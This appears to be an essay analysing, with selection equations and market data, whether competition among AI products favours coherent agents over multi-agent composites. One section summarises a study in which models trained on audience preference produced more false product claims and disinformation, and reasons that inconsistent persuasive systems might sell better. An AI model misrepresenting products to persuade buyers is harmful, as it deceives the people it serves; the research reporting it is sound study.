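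The same confusion could arise with AI. A company with a well-known brand might keep customers despite an inconsistent product, while a more coherent rival sells at a discount to attract them. Comparing revenue alone would make coherence look useless, even if all of the rival's customers chose it for its coherence. To detect the effect of coherence, one would have to compare products with similar brands and prices.

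There is also some direct evidence that concentration matters. *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?* (Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri, 2017), a study of new American firms, found that selection through growth was stronger in less concentrated sectors, in services and in low-technology industries. More productive newcomers were more likely to survive, but productivity and profitability explained only a modest part of the variation in which firms closed. The market for frontier models is concentrated and high-tech, so this evidence suggests that selection there would be weaker than average. Market share can still move quickly, as the 19 points that changed hands in a year show, but Dosi and colleagues' measure of selection depends on whether the movement follows quality. If AI resembled manufacturing in this respect, most change in coherence would come from developers rebuilding their own systems.

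### Many products on a few models

The number of frontier developers may be the wrong number to count, because a few base models can support thousands of agent products. The companies that sell these products decide how many agents to use, what each one may do and whether a critic can veto the result. Whether the factory's purchasing service is a composite depends more on those decisions than on who trained the underlying model. Menlo Ventures (2025) counted at least 10 AI products with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue and 50 with more than $100 million, though model APIs led the list.

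The reply is right about designs that product companies can change. With 100 competing products instead of five, customers have more choice, and a 5% advantage matters much more relative to chance. But products built on the same base model share whatever it contributes, so a thousand products on three models could arrange agents in a thousand ways and still have only three sets of weights among them. Athey and Scott Morton (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* that search engines, writing assistants and customer service platforms all depend on a few foundation models. If a model tends to pursue some aim of its own across tasks, every product built on it may inherit that tendency, and customers can't avoid it by switching between those products.

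Independent products may also be losing market share. Menlo estimates that in one year, revenue from the AI labs' own coding agents rose from $1 billion to $24 billion, while the rest of the coding market grew 2.9 times to $10 billion. The rest's share of the market therefore fell from about 78% to 29%. This gives the labs' products an s of roughly 0.5 per quarter, enough to go from 10% to 90% of the market in about two years. The starting figure of $1 billion is a round number, so this estimate of s is rough.

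It is nevertheless an example of very strong selection in a real AI market. The products that spread were those sold by the company that trains the model, which could have helped them through price, early access to new models or better integration. Coherence is only one possible explanation, and the labs' coding tools can themselves run teams of agents. The shift means that a few companies increasingly decide how agents are arranged as well as which model they use. The frontier labs' share of all business spending on AI in use rose from 50% to 69%.

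Models whose weights anyone can download received 4% of spending in Menlo's estimates but accounted for 19% of usage, up from 11% the year before. Composites built on such models could spread widely while hardly appearing in any revenue index.

### Late entrants in a simulated market

If coherent systems arrive after composites have won customers, their success depends on how easily latecomers can win customers too. In *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which users learn from experience which model to ask. Ten users could choose among six language models. In each step, five users each asked a factual question, mostly picking models they already preferred but occasionally trying others. They then adjusted their preferences based on whether the answer was correct. After 100 steps, a seventh model entered, and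 the simulation ran for another 100.

The researchers compared each entrant's share of questions with a "fair" share, proportional to its score on an ordinary benchmark.

| Entrant | Fair share | Actual share after entry | Concentration index, before and after entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, the strongest model | 28.9% | 36.0% | 1,941 to 2,430 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, an average model | 13.2% | 12.0% | 3,177 to 3,789 |

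Kim, Salemi and colleagues suggest that a highly concentrated market makes it hard for a newcomer to gain the share its quality would imply. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because the entrants differed in quality as well as in the markets they joined. DeepSeek fell short of its "fair" share by only about one point. It did no better in the other market, where it had been present from the start and received 11.6% in the second half. The "fair" standard is also debatable, since well-informed users who cared only about accuracy would all choose the best model.

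In the second half, both markets contained the same seven models, but Qwen3 received 57.8% of the questions in the market where it had started early and 36.0% in the one it had just entered. Some of the 22-point gap arose because users took time to discover the newcomer, and with only ten users, a good deal of it may be luck. Individual models' shares sometimes fell almost to zero and then recovered.

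In the simulation, the best model took first place in the market it joined late. But the simulation leaves out prices, contracts and brands, all of which could make it harder for a latecomer to catch up. A coherent system that clearly outperformed established composites could probably still take first place, while one that was only slightly better might gain customers slowly because they seldom try anything new.

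## Rapid model replacement and what successors inherit

In the simulated market, every model stayed on sale unchanged until the end. Real models can disappear within months, often because their own maker replaces them. Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon on 1 October 2026 and replaced it about seven weeks later with Gemini 4 Neon, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. Neon also replaced Argon in the Gemini app, as Constantin reports in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (2026). People who used Argon there had to stop using it, whether or not they were satisfied with it.

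### Replacement without selection

Turnover counts every replacement of a system in use, whatever the reason. It includes models that their makers retire on schedule, even though those models haven't lost to a competitor.

Suppose two makers sell purchasing services and both replace their product during the same quarter (the numbers are invented):

| | Maker A | Maker B | Market average |
|---|---|---|---|
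| Share at the start | 60% | 40% | |
| Coherence score at the start | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.540 |
| Share at the end | 57% | 43% | |
| Successor's coherence score | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.593 |

Turnover is 100%, because nobody ends the quarter on the system they started with. The average score has risen by 0.053. The selection term of the Price equation is the change in each maker's share times its old score, summed over makers, or 0.03 × 0.60 − 0.03 × 0.50 = 0.003. The transmission term is 0.05, the improvement from each product to its successor. Selection therefore accounts for about 6% of the rise.

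Maker B still has an advantage, with growth corresponding to an s of 0.12 per quarter, enough to take it from 10% to 90% of the market in about nine years. If both makers replaced their products twice a quarter, with the same improvement each time, the transmission term would double and the selection term would stay at 0.003. Fast replacement can therefore occur alongside weak selection, and it makes selection a smaller part of the total change.

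A retirement alone doesn't show what customers thought of the model. Willison (2026), a blogger who follows Google's pricing, notes that Argon had cost the same as Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google recommends for its hardest projects. Some customers may already have switched from Argon to Carbon. A model can also be unavailable while it leads its rivals. Claude Fable 5 was in this position in June 2026, when it led a widely used index of model ability by four points, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), the testing firm that runs the index.

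### Turnover among the most-used models

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) measured turnover with data from two marketplaces, OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure. OpenRouter lets app developers reach hundreds of models through a single connection, and the researchers collected its published prices and token counts. Azure's records cover each customer firm's daily use from July 2023 to June 2025. OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately startups, and nearly half of its recent tokens went to programming. Azure probably has more established customers, but OpenAI's models were the only ones widely used there in that period.

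In December 2025, the ten most-used models on OpenRouter processed about 60% of its tokens, and none of them had been released ten months earlier. Their combined share four months before December was 20% according to the paper's introduction, while its detailed account gives about 30% for September. The leading model typically held first place for only a few months.

Treating this turnover as selection would give a very large value of s. A rise from 30% to 60% in three months corresponds to an s of 1.25 per quarter, which would take a trait from 10% to 90% of the market in less than a year. But the ten models are the top ten because they had grown, so this calculation has the same hindsight problem as one based on the successful lines in Pilgrim and colleagues' neutral control. Some of the growth also came from makers' new models displacing their old ones. In programming, the same maker kept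 the lead through three changes of model, from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 and then to Claude 4 and 4.5.

Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter's tokens at some point in 2025. Anthropic's share peaked at 50% early in the year, and Google's rose to just above 40% by midyear. Concentration stayed roughly stable because the companies mostly exchanged places at the top.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a 2026 version by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, again reports frequent turnover among both leading models and their makers. It also finds that the price of a given level of ability has fallen roughly a thousandfold. This version uses only the OpenRouter data, so it is not an independent check on the earlier result.

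### Upgrades and switches between makers

Demirer and colleagues tracked daily token use for 20 days before and after several launches to see where a new model's users come from. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as many tokens as use of the new model grew. Use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. Claude 4 Sonnet then took demand from Claude 3.7 in the same way, though many users stayed with the older model.

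Under the Price equation, these upgrades count as selection only if the unit is the version. The lineage seems the better unit for judging whether competition favours coherence. Customers can accept or refuse an upgrade, but Anthropic decides what it contains, and a customer who upgrades for better code also gets any change in coherence.

Other launches hardly displaced existing models. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 won a huge share within a week, helped by subsidised prices and deals with coding apps, one of which offered it free, but use of Claude 4 Sonnet and the other leading models continued on its earlier trend. Demirer and colleagues conclude that Grok enlarged the market.

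There may still have been selection, because the Price equation depends on relative growth. Suppose 400 customers each use a composite, and a new, unified product attracts 100 users who had no AI system before. The composites' share falls from 100% to 80%, although none of them has lost a customer. In a growing market, their share can shrink for years while their number rises, so it can be misleading to say that competition weeds them out. If the danger depends on how many systems of a given kind are running, the fall in share matters less than it seems.

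The 20-day windows would miss customers who switch makers slowly, and they are reliable only if nothing else disturbed the market around a launch. a16z's January 2026 survey, which covers a longer period, found that Anthropic and Google took share from OpenAI while spending on all three grew strongly. Some demand therefore does move between makers over several months.

Fradkin presented the findings at a workshop. *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, a post about the workshop by the research group MIT FutureTech, describes surprise that old models keep users on OpenRouter, where switching models is very easy. The post suggests that trying new models may be expensive, that users may have built their software around one model, or that the models may really differ in ways customers value. Either of the first two would weaken selection, because customers would keep an inferior model even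 if they knew of a better one. The third is compatible with strong selection within particular kinds of work.

### Releases and tests

Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Counting from Argon, Google released a new model about every 16 days. Neon scored only one point more than Carbon on the firm's index, 61 against 60, but cost about 17% less per task and took about 40% less time. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) describes a pace of roughly one release every five weeks among Google's smaller models.

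Figures on how long customers take to test a model are hard to find, but the time can be roughly estimated. Suppose the factory's purchasing service gets 88% of orders right with its current model and would get 92% right with a new one. The factory needs about 880 orders with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. If it places 100 orders a week and divides them equally between the models, the test takes about four months. A test that began when the first of the four Flash models came out would still have been running when the fourth was released.

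The factory could finish much sooner by replaying old orders, since a model can process 880 of them in an afternoon. This works for mistakes that show up within a single order. But to find out whether the service puts the same price on a day's delay in December as in March, the factory must either wait nine months or simulate those months realistically. At Google's recent pace, about 17 new models would appear in that time. Fast replacement therefore weakens selection for long-term consistency more than selection for accuracy.

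Customers could skip the test and choose a maker by the record of its earlier models. This selects for coherence only to the extent that coherence carries over to later models. If coherence has correlation r between one version and the next, and each replacement is alike, then on average r^k of the coherence advantage that customers selected for remains after k replacements. After three replacements, about half remains if r = 0.8, and an eighth if r = 0.5.

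Rankings of makers can change quickly. Around the middle of 2026, SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* put Google's chance of regaining the technical lead at zero. In early September, Fortune reported that Google's best model was tenth on Artificial Analysis' main index. In November, Google's Neon came third on that index and first on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents. A customer who had left Google over its weak summer would have selected against a lineage that was about to improve.

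Successors also don't improve in every respect. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) found that Gemini 3.6 Flash matched its predecessor's overall score and took half as long per task, but scored three points lower on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Coherence could also decline while a maker works on speed, and customers might upgrade anyway.

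### Older models and second models

Many companies don't upgrade to newer models. In a survey by the investment firm a16z, 75% of Anthropic's customers had one of its newest models in production, but only 46% of OpenAI's customers had GPT-5.2 or 5.2 Pro. OpenAI's customers had often adopted its older models early and kept them because they "work well enough". a16z's survey from the year before found that buyers were evaluating models more rigorously, while increasingly complex workflows made switching more expensive.

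A system that only has to work well enough faces weak selection once it does. If the factory's service delivers the right parts on time, its manager has little reason to spend four months testing a replacement that would save a few dollars on inconsistent orders.

In a16z's newer survey, 81% of companies had at least three model families in production or under test, up from 68% less than a year earlier. This seems to conflict with Demirer and colleagues' finding that in any month more than half of Azure's customer firms used a single model. Most firms that used at least two in June 2025 still put over 90% of their use on one.

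Both findings can be true, because a company that sends 92% of its tokens to one model, 5% to a second and 3% to a third counts as a user of three families in the survey and as a concentrated user in the Azure data. The survey also includes models that companies are still testing, and it covers large companies that may be ahead of others in adopting AI. The Azure figures include only what a firm buys through Azure, so a firm that uses GPT-4o there and Claude elsewhere appears to use one model.

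However, experimentation probably doesn't explain all of the 81%. In the survey, 78% of companies had OpenAI's models in production and 44% had Anthropic's, so at least 22% must have had both. On Azure, too, a substantial minority of the firms with several models gave the second one at least 15% of their use. These companies can compare models on real work and shift tasks between them, which makes selection faster. For the rest, a second model is mainly a way to monitor the alternatives.

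### What passes to the next model

A developer can build a successor by copying its predecessor's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how a model responds, and training the copy further. The developer can instead train a model from scratch but reuse the old data, such as documents and human ratings of answers, or the old recipe, meaning the mix and order of training stages. Outsiders usually can't tell how much of the old weights, data or recipe a new model has inherited.

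Two other parts of an AI product can outlast the model. One is the harness, the agent software that gives a model its tools, memory and any subagents. The other is the set of prompts, which the customer may have written. If the seller of the purchasing service installs a new model under the planner, the negotiator and the checker, all the weights change, but the service remains a composite because the three still have separate instructions and the checker still has its veto. If the seller instead kept the old weights and had one agent do all three jobs, the service would no longer be a composite, even though the model had not changed.

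The harness can greatly affect a model's performance. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* reports that Neon scored 12.8% on the coding test SWE-sweep in a plain harness and 39.0% in Google's own product, Antigravity. The weights were the same, so the harness tripled the score, though Google had an interest in a comparison that favors Antigravity. Antigravity also lets Neon direct several copies of the faster model Hydrogen at once. Google can later replace both models and keep this arrangement, so a composite design may last through many generations of models.

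A prompt copied exactly to a new model may not have the same effect. If a negotiator's prompt tells the old model to "push hard on price", the same words may make a new model reject good offers, which changes the balance between cost and speed. This is one reason customers with carefully tuned prompts may prefer to stay with an old model.

### Copying between developers

Developers also take traits from each other's lineages. In distillation, a developer trains a model to reproduce the answers of another, usually larger, model. Demirer and colleagues found distilled models in use, along with versions of open models that other firms had trained further. Of the 85 model makers on OpenRouter, 75 release open models, whose weights anyone can download. Developers can also imitate a product's design, for example by adding a critic with a veto after seeing a rival do so. Employees who change jobs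 bring methods that their old employer never published. It isn't clear how much of any one company's progress comes from such moves.

These channels transmit different things. Distillation from a closed model captures how the model answers a sample of questions, but it may miss how consistently the model behaves over months. Someone hired from a rival can explain how the rival trained for that consistency but can't legally bring the weights.

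Copying spreads a useful trait quickly but leaves selection less to work on, as in Lo and Zhao's model of lineages that learn. Suppose one coherent lineage has an initial advantage s₀ that shrinks in proportion to the gap, and rivals close a fraction c of the gap each quarter. The total rise in the coherent lineage's log odds, however long one waits, is

s₀ + s₀(1 − c) + s₀(1 − c)² + … = s₀ / c.

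With s₀ = 0.05 and c = 0.2, the total is 0.25. A lineage that starts with 10% of the market therefore never exceeds 12.5%. Without copying, the same advantage would take it to 90% in 22 years.

The coherent lineage's trait would spread much faster than its market share. Suppose the coherent lineage scores 0.8 and its rivals score 0.5. After ten quarters of copying, the rivals reach 0.77, and the market average rises from 0.53 to 0.77. Selection between lineages accounts for less than 2% of that rise. If the rivals closed only 2% of the gap each quarter, the coherent lineage could eventually reach about 58% of the market, so the outcome depends heavily on how easily rivals can copy the trait.

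A developer that imitates the market leader may copy the leader's inconsistencies along with its strengths, so imitation does not in itself favour coherence. If the leader sells a successful composite, its imitators will build composites too.

### Lineages as units of selection

Treating a lineage as something that evolves requires assumptions about reproduction. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, sets out what they are. The paper asks which distinctions about the world competition leads language models to preserve. It treats whole trained models as the organisms and regards the training of a single model as growth rather than evolution. Models then form a Darwinian population if four conditions hold:

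1. New models inherit much of their structure from parent models.
2. Lineages differ because of changes that they pass on.
3. The more successful a model is in use, the more likely developers are to keep it, copy it or build on it.
4. That success depends on the performance of the whole trained model.

Standard equations for selection also require that a model's success not depend on which other models are present, that developers choose parent models in proportion to their success, and that the tasks stay roughly the same over the period studied.

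Commercial AI at least partly meets the first two conditions. Developers reuse recipes and data, and there are many variants, although few are at the frontier. The third condition is doubtful. Google withdrew Argon after seven weeks, but a developer with ample funds can build on any model it considers promising, whether or not it is popular. Commercial AI also meets the fourth condition poorly, since Neon's score tripled in a different harness. Customers buy the model and software together, and may reward a model for abilities that come from the software.

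The condition about other models does not hold for individual versions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost its users because Claude 3.7 Sonnet arrived, although its abilities had not changed. The condition may hold better for whole lineages, because most launches had little immediate effect on other makers. Dalla Riva accepts that the assumptions suit small laboratory populations better than commercial markets.

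Dalla Riva regards deliberate engineering and copying between developers as mostly harmless departures from the theory, because they speed up the search without changing what it finds. This is reasonable for predicting where a population will end up, but the departures are serious when measuring the strength of selection, because they can produce nearly all the change that an observer might attribute to it.

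Dalla Riva also argues that long-range logical consistency has only a weak effect on which word comes next, so training on text rewards it only slightly. Stronger pressure has to come from later training or from the tests and users that determine which lineages continue, and it exists only if somebody measures consistency.

Dalla Riva tested this mechanism in very small language models, using brackets in computer code. Each model's recipe set the fraction of its training code that kept its brackets. A model's score measured how much better it predicted valid code than code with scrambled brackets. Models scored about zero when none of their training code had brackets, 0.46 when 10% did, and 0.78 when all of it did. When higher-scoring models had more descendants, the average fraction in the population rose from 47% to 89% over 25 generations. An engineer who had seen the scores could have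 set the fraction to 100% in the next recipe.

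## Shifting customer demands

In Dalla Riva's simulation, the same trait was advantageous for 25 generations, but customers rarely want the same thing for that long. A trait can gain market share while customers want it and lose that share when they want something else, so selection accumulates only if the same trait stays advantageous.

### An advantage that reverses

Suppose, using invented numbers, that factories' demands alternate from quarter to quarter. In one quarter, factories are signing yearly supply contracts and want a purchasing service that behaves steadily, so coherent services grow 1.3 times as fast as their rivals. In the next, factories are cutting costs, and coherent services grow only 0.8 times as fast because they use more tokens on planning.

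Every two quarters, the coherent services' odds are 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04 times what they were. The average log advantage per quarter is

s = ½ (ln 1.3 + ln 0.8) ≈ 0.0196.

At that rate, coherent services need about 224 quarters, or 56 years, to grow from 10% to 90% of the market. If the advantage of 1.3 had lasted, they would have needed only 17 quarters.

Growth multiplies from one quarter to the next, so the ordinary average of 1.3 and 0.8 overstates the advantage. That average is 1.05, which would imply a steady 5% advantage and about 90 quarters. If the bad quarters were slightly worse, at 0.75, the ordinary average would still be above 1, but coherent services would slowly disappear.

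The order of good and bad quarters affects market share along the way, but not the long-run rate. With eight good quarters followed by eight bad ones, coherent services rise from 10% of the market to 48% and then fall back to 13%. Someone who measured s during the first two years would think coherent services were about to take over the market. If each quarter is good or bad at random, with equal chances, coherent services have a 32% chance of ending ten years with a smaller share, even though demand favours them on average.

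### Different jobs, different models

Customers also differ from one another at any given time. Demirer and colleagues used an index of ability to compare the models that OpenRouter's customers used for different kinds of work in late 2025. The best available model scored just above 0.7. Models used for programming averaged 0.51, compared with 0.47 for science, 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. Customers also used weaker models for role-play.

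Prices varied even more. Customers working on search engine optimisation paid an average of $1.40 per million prompt tokens, compared with $0.17 for translation and $0.16 for legal work. Legal users were still among the quickest to adopt new models, so customers can't simply be ranked by how much they care about quality. No model led in every kind of work.

The index measures ability, not coherence, but demand for coherence probably varies in a similar way. A long software project may require consistency from month to month, but translating one page does not.

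Such differences can keep several designs in use. Suppose half of the market is year-long projects, where coherent systems have an s of 0.10 per quarter, and the other half is short jobs, where their s is −0.06. Coherent systems would win the projects within a decade or so, disappear from the short jobs, and then stay at about half of the market for as long as both kinds of customer remained. A forecast based on their average s of 0.02 would wrongly show them slowly taking over the whole market.

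This result holds only if customers treat the designs as poor substitutes for each other. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis at New York University, estimates how use shifts when prices change. If one product's price rises by 10%, use of a typical rival rises by about 1.3% when both are open models or both are proprietary, but by less than 0.1% when one is open and the other proprietary. This suggests that AI products can have separate niches even on a platform where switching is technically easy. However, Lisk chose these two groups in advance and had to combine individual models into broader products because the models' prices hardly changed. The thesis therefore doesn't show that coherent systems and composites occupy separate niches.

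One company can also buy models of more than one design. Model-serving platforms carry many open and Chinese models, and Ramp's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) found that 96.4% of businesses buying model access through these platforms also paid OpenAI or Anthropic.

### From chat to agents

The work customers give AI has changed too. Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses, counts three generative AI "paradigms" in four years, beginning with autocomplete in June 2022 and chat that November. Okta says each one changed how platforms win market share.

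Menlo Ventures reports that agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, overtook human-driven use on OpenRouter in early February 2026 and now account for 80% of all tokens there. Agents' token use grew 37-fold after February, while human-driven use grew fivefold. Over roughly nine months, these growth rates give agents an s of about 0.7 per quarter, enough to go from 10% to 90% of tokens in a year and a half. Menlo invests in both OpenRouter and Anthropic, and it describes Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model as the turning point. Token counts also exaggerate the change, because an agent can use far more tokens on a task than a person does in a conversation.

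The shift from chatbots to agents probably makes coordinated behaviour more valuable, because an agent that changes its approach halfway through a job may undo its own work. Consistency matters less for a chatbot, whose answer can be useful even if it contradicts what it told someone else.

However, customers have spent most where they can easily check the results. Menlo estimates that coding ($34.0 billion) and chatbots ($25.0 billion) make up 76% of business spending on AI applications. It argues that these uses lead because they give agents an environment to act in, workflows to learn and results they can verify. Easy checking may weaken the demand for coherence, because a customer with good software tests can reject a bad attempt and ask for another.

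### How fast business customers changed suppliers

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, publishes a monthly index of how many of its business customers pay each AI company. In October 2025, 14.3% paid Anthropic and 35.8% paid OpenAI (Ramp, *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*, 2025). Anthropic's share had reached 19.5% by January 2026 (Ramp, *Anthropic's breakout month*, 2026), and it passed OpenAI's in April. The newest edition, in Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), covers October 2026.

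| Period | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI | Anthropic's s relative to OpenAI, per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 to January 2026 | 14.3% to 19.5% | 35.8% to 35.9% | 0.31 |
| January to April 2026 | 19.5% to 34.4% | 35.9% to 32.3% | 0.67 |
| June to October 2026 | 42.4% to 44.8% | 39.5% to 40.6% | 0.02 |

OpenAI's rise from 32.3% in April to 39.5% in June is so large that Ramp has probably revised its figures, so the last row can't be read as a continuation of the first two. The growth rates within each row are still informative. At the spring rate, Anthropic's customer base would double relative to OpenAI's in about one quarter, but at the more recent rate it would take more than eight years.

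Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, doubted in the spring that the lead would last. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* gives three reasons:

- Anthropic earns more when customers use more tokens, so it has an incentive to steer them towards expensive models. Customers who want to save money may leave.
- Claude's users had been complaining about outages, usage limits and worse results.
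- A model update had tripled the token cost of any prompt with an image.

Only the complaints about worse results might relate to coherence, and Kharazian doesn't say what had got worse. Kharazian also said that OpenAI's coding agent was good and cheaper for the same tasks, and that switching costs were minimal. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI vendor, and that 52% of businesses paying Anthropic or OpenAI paid both.

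Attitudes to cost changed just as quickly. Early in 2026, some employees at Meta competed for titles such as "Token Legend" by having agents do hours of research just to use up tokens, according to SemiAnalysis' *tokenbudgeting our conversations*. Uber spent its annual budget for two coding agents in four months, then limited each employee to $1,500 a month unless the company approved more. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that by September some businesses were making cheaper models the company-wide default. A large team of agents that suited customers early in the year would have been a liability once they began limiting costs, as wordy agents were in Pilgrim and colleagues' token market.

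Customers moved only partly to cheaper models. In October, the most capable models' share of spending rose slightly, from 67.7% to 69.5%. But customer support, which Kharazian expects to suit cheaper, faster models, grew from 0.8% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in June to 13.3% in October. Engineering still accounted for 72%. SpaceXAI's share of paying businesses grew by half in one month, to 6.3%.

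Customers are also signing shorter contracts, which let them reconsider their choices sooner. In a survey of technology executives, Battery Ventures' *State of Enterprise Tech Spending* (2026) found that 25% of enterprise contracts now last 25 to 36 months, compared with 55% historically. Nearly half now last 13 to 24 months. Shorter contracts make selection respond faster to demand, including when demand reverses.

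The Ramp index is a limited measure of demand. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* points out that it counts how many companies pay a supplier, regardless of how much they spend, and that most of those companies are American. The index probably also misses many of Google's users because they get Gemini as part of a larger software package.

Spending is far more concentrated than the customer counts suggest. Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue, and that many of these are venture-backed companies in technology, finance or technical services. Companies this similar are more likely to change their preferences together, whereas many changes among thousands of unrelated customers would cancel out. This makes large swings in s more likely.

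### When audiences reward persuasion

Payment data show which companies customers chose, but not how those choices would change a model's behaviour. El and Zou (2025) studied this in *Moloch's Bargain* by training two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Each model wrote two versions of every text. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty readers with different personalities, who each chose between the two. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most readers preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments.

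The trained models won between 50% and 57.5% of contests against their untrained versions. El and Zou also used GPT-4o to look for harmful content, such as false product claims and disinformation. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though the models were told to stay truthful. One pitch included the claim that a watch case was made of silicone, which was not in the product description.

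Many of these increases started from low rates. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, which the paper reports as a 188.6% increase. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain increased deceptive marketing by only 5.7%.

Persuasiveness and misrepresentation didn't always rise together. With one method, misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, although the model won almost no extra sales. Llama's social media posts became more popular while their disinformation rate fell from 7.8% to as low as 5.5%. The gain in persuasiveness carried over to people, at least in sales, where they preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

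The experiment didn't measure coherence, and a system can be persuasive without being very coherent. A buyer who reads one pitch can't compare it with what the system told other buyers, so a system that promises low prices to one customer and premium quality to the next might sell more than one that describes the product consistently. Demand for persuasive systems could therefore favour inconsistent ones, and customers might not discover the inconsistency for a long time.

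### Reliability as a lasting demand

These swings in demand might matter less if customers in every niche want the same basic thing. A coding team, a law firm and a factory, for example, each want an agent to finish a long job without contradicting itself.

Longer tasks also make reliability more valuable. Suppose one agent gets each step right 99% of the time and another 99.9%. On a ten-step task they succeed 90% and 99% of the time, a difference that many customers would overlook. On a 100-step task they succeed 37% and 90% of the time. If customers keep giving agents longer tasks, the better agent's advantage will grow even if neither agent changes.

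A small, lasting advantage can matter more than a large one that reverses. If a lasting demand for reliability added 0.05 to s in every quarter of the alternating example, average s would rise from about 0.02 to 0.07. Coherent services would then go from 10% to 90% of the market in 63 quarters instead of 224. Lasting demand of this kind is the strongest reason to expect selection to accumulate despite changing tastes, although the shift in this example would still take almost 16 years.

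But a composite can be reliable without a unified goal if it uses a checker or a shared plan. Kim and colleagues' coordinated teams did about as well as single agents. A lasting demand for reliability would therefore put steady pressure on badly coordinated composites, while well-coordinated ones could survive.

Evidence suggests that companies drop AI agents for more ordinary reasons. The research firm Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. Of these, inadequate risk controls come closest to a coherence problem, but as with the money pump, spending limits can help without making the agent more consistent.

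In a later survey of 782 IT managers, Gartner (2026) found that 28% of AI uses fully succeeded and 20% failed outright. Managers with at least one success mainly credited integrating AI into existing workflows and having executives' support. The survey covered AI in general, not just agents, but it suggests that fitting a customer's procedures can matter a great deal, which could help composites. For example, a factory that already separates planning, buying and approval might prefer a service with the same divisions.

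Most customers may not yet need an agent that stays consistent for days without supervision. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that Sunday's share of businesses' weekly token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026. If agents worked evenly through the week, Sunday's share would be 14.3%. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours, which gives them a chance to correct inconsistencies.

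A reader objected that customer requests mostly arrive on weekdays, so even a fully autonomous support agent would have little to do on Sundays. Another reader wrote that AT&T has nearly 500 agent workflows in production, all of which began under human oversight. Each gains autonomy only after its accuracy passes a threshold in the mid-to-high 90s percent. If other companies follow a similar rule, greater reliability will give an agent a large advantage up to the threshold and a much smaller one beyond it. Selection would then remove agents that fall short but do little to distinguish between composite and unified systems that both pass.

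## Developers as the ones who select

A company such as AT&T can choose only among finished agents. By then the developer has discarded far more candidates than any customer will see, including attempts at a task that scored badly, saved copies of a model that did worse on a test, and prompts that made the model forget a deadline. This inner loop of selection doesn't involve customers and can run much faster than a market.

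### From training to redesign

Suppose the seller of the factory's purchasing service trains a new version.

1. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same order several times, and a grader (usually a program or another model) scores each attempt. The training software then adjusts the weights so that whatever the model did in the better attempts becomes more likely.
2. For evaluation, the seller saves copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, runs them through the same tests and keeps the best.
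3. In a trial release, the seller sends a small share of real orders to the chosen checkpoint and compares the results with those of the current version.
4. In redesign, engineers study the failures and rewrite the prompts, the harness or the recipe for the next model.

Each update of the weights is one round of selection among patterns of behaviour. Let p be the share of attempts in which the model follows some pattern, such as checking delivery dates before it bargains. Let R₁ be the average reward with the pattern and R₂ the average without it. In the plainest form of reinforcement learning, an update changes the pattern's log odds by

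k × p(1 − p) × (R₁ − R₂),

where k sets the size of the step. The factor p(1 − p) is there because a pattern has to occur before the grader can reward it. In a market with steady growth, by contrast, the log odds rise by the same s each period, however rare the trait.

Suppose an update takes ten minutes and adds 0.01 to the log odds when p is one half (both numbers are invented).

| Pattern's share at the start | Updates until it reaches 90% | Time |
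|---|---|---|
| 10% | 664 | under 5 days |
| 1% | 3,037 | 3 weeks |
| 0.1% | 25,652 | 6 months |

A market with an s of 0.01 per quarter would need 110 years for the first of these changes. But a trait's initial rarity slows its spread much more in training than in a market. A trait that starts at 1% instead of 10% takes about 50% longer to spread among customers, and more than four times as long to spread in training.

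Evaluation involves fewer rounds of selection, though each can be strong. On average, the best of 20 checkpoints scores 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. If test scores correlate at 0.3 with coherence, the chosen checkpoint will be about 0.56 standard deviations more coherent than the average one. If the correlation is zero, choosing the top scorer does not increase coherence on average.

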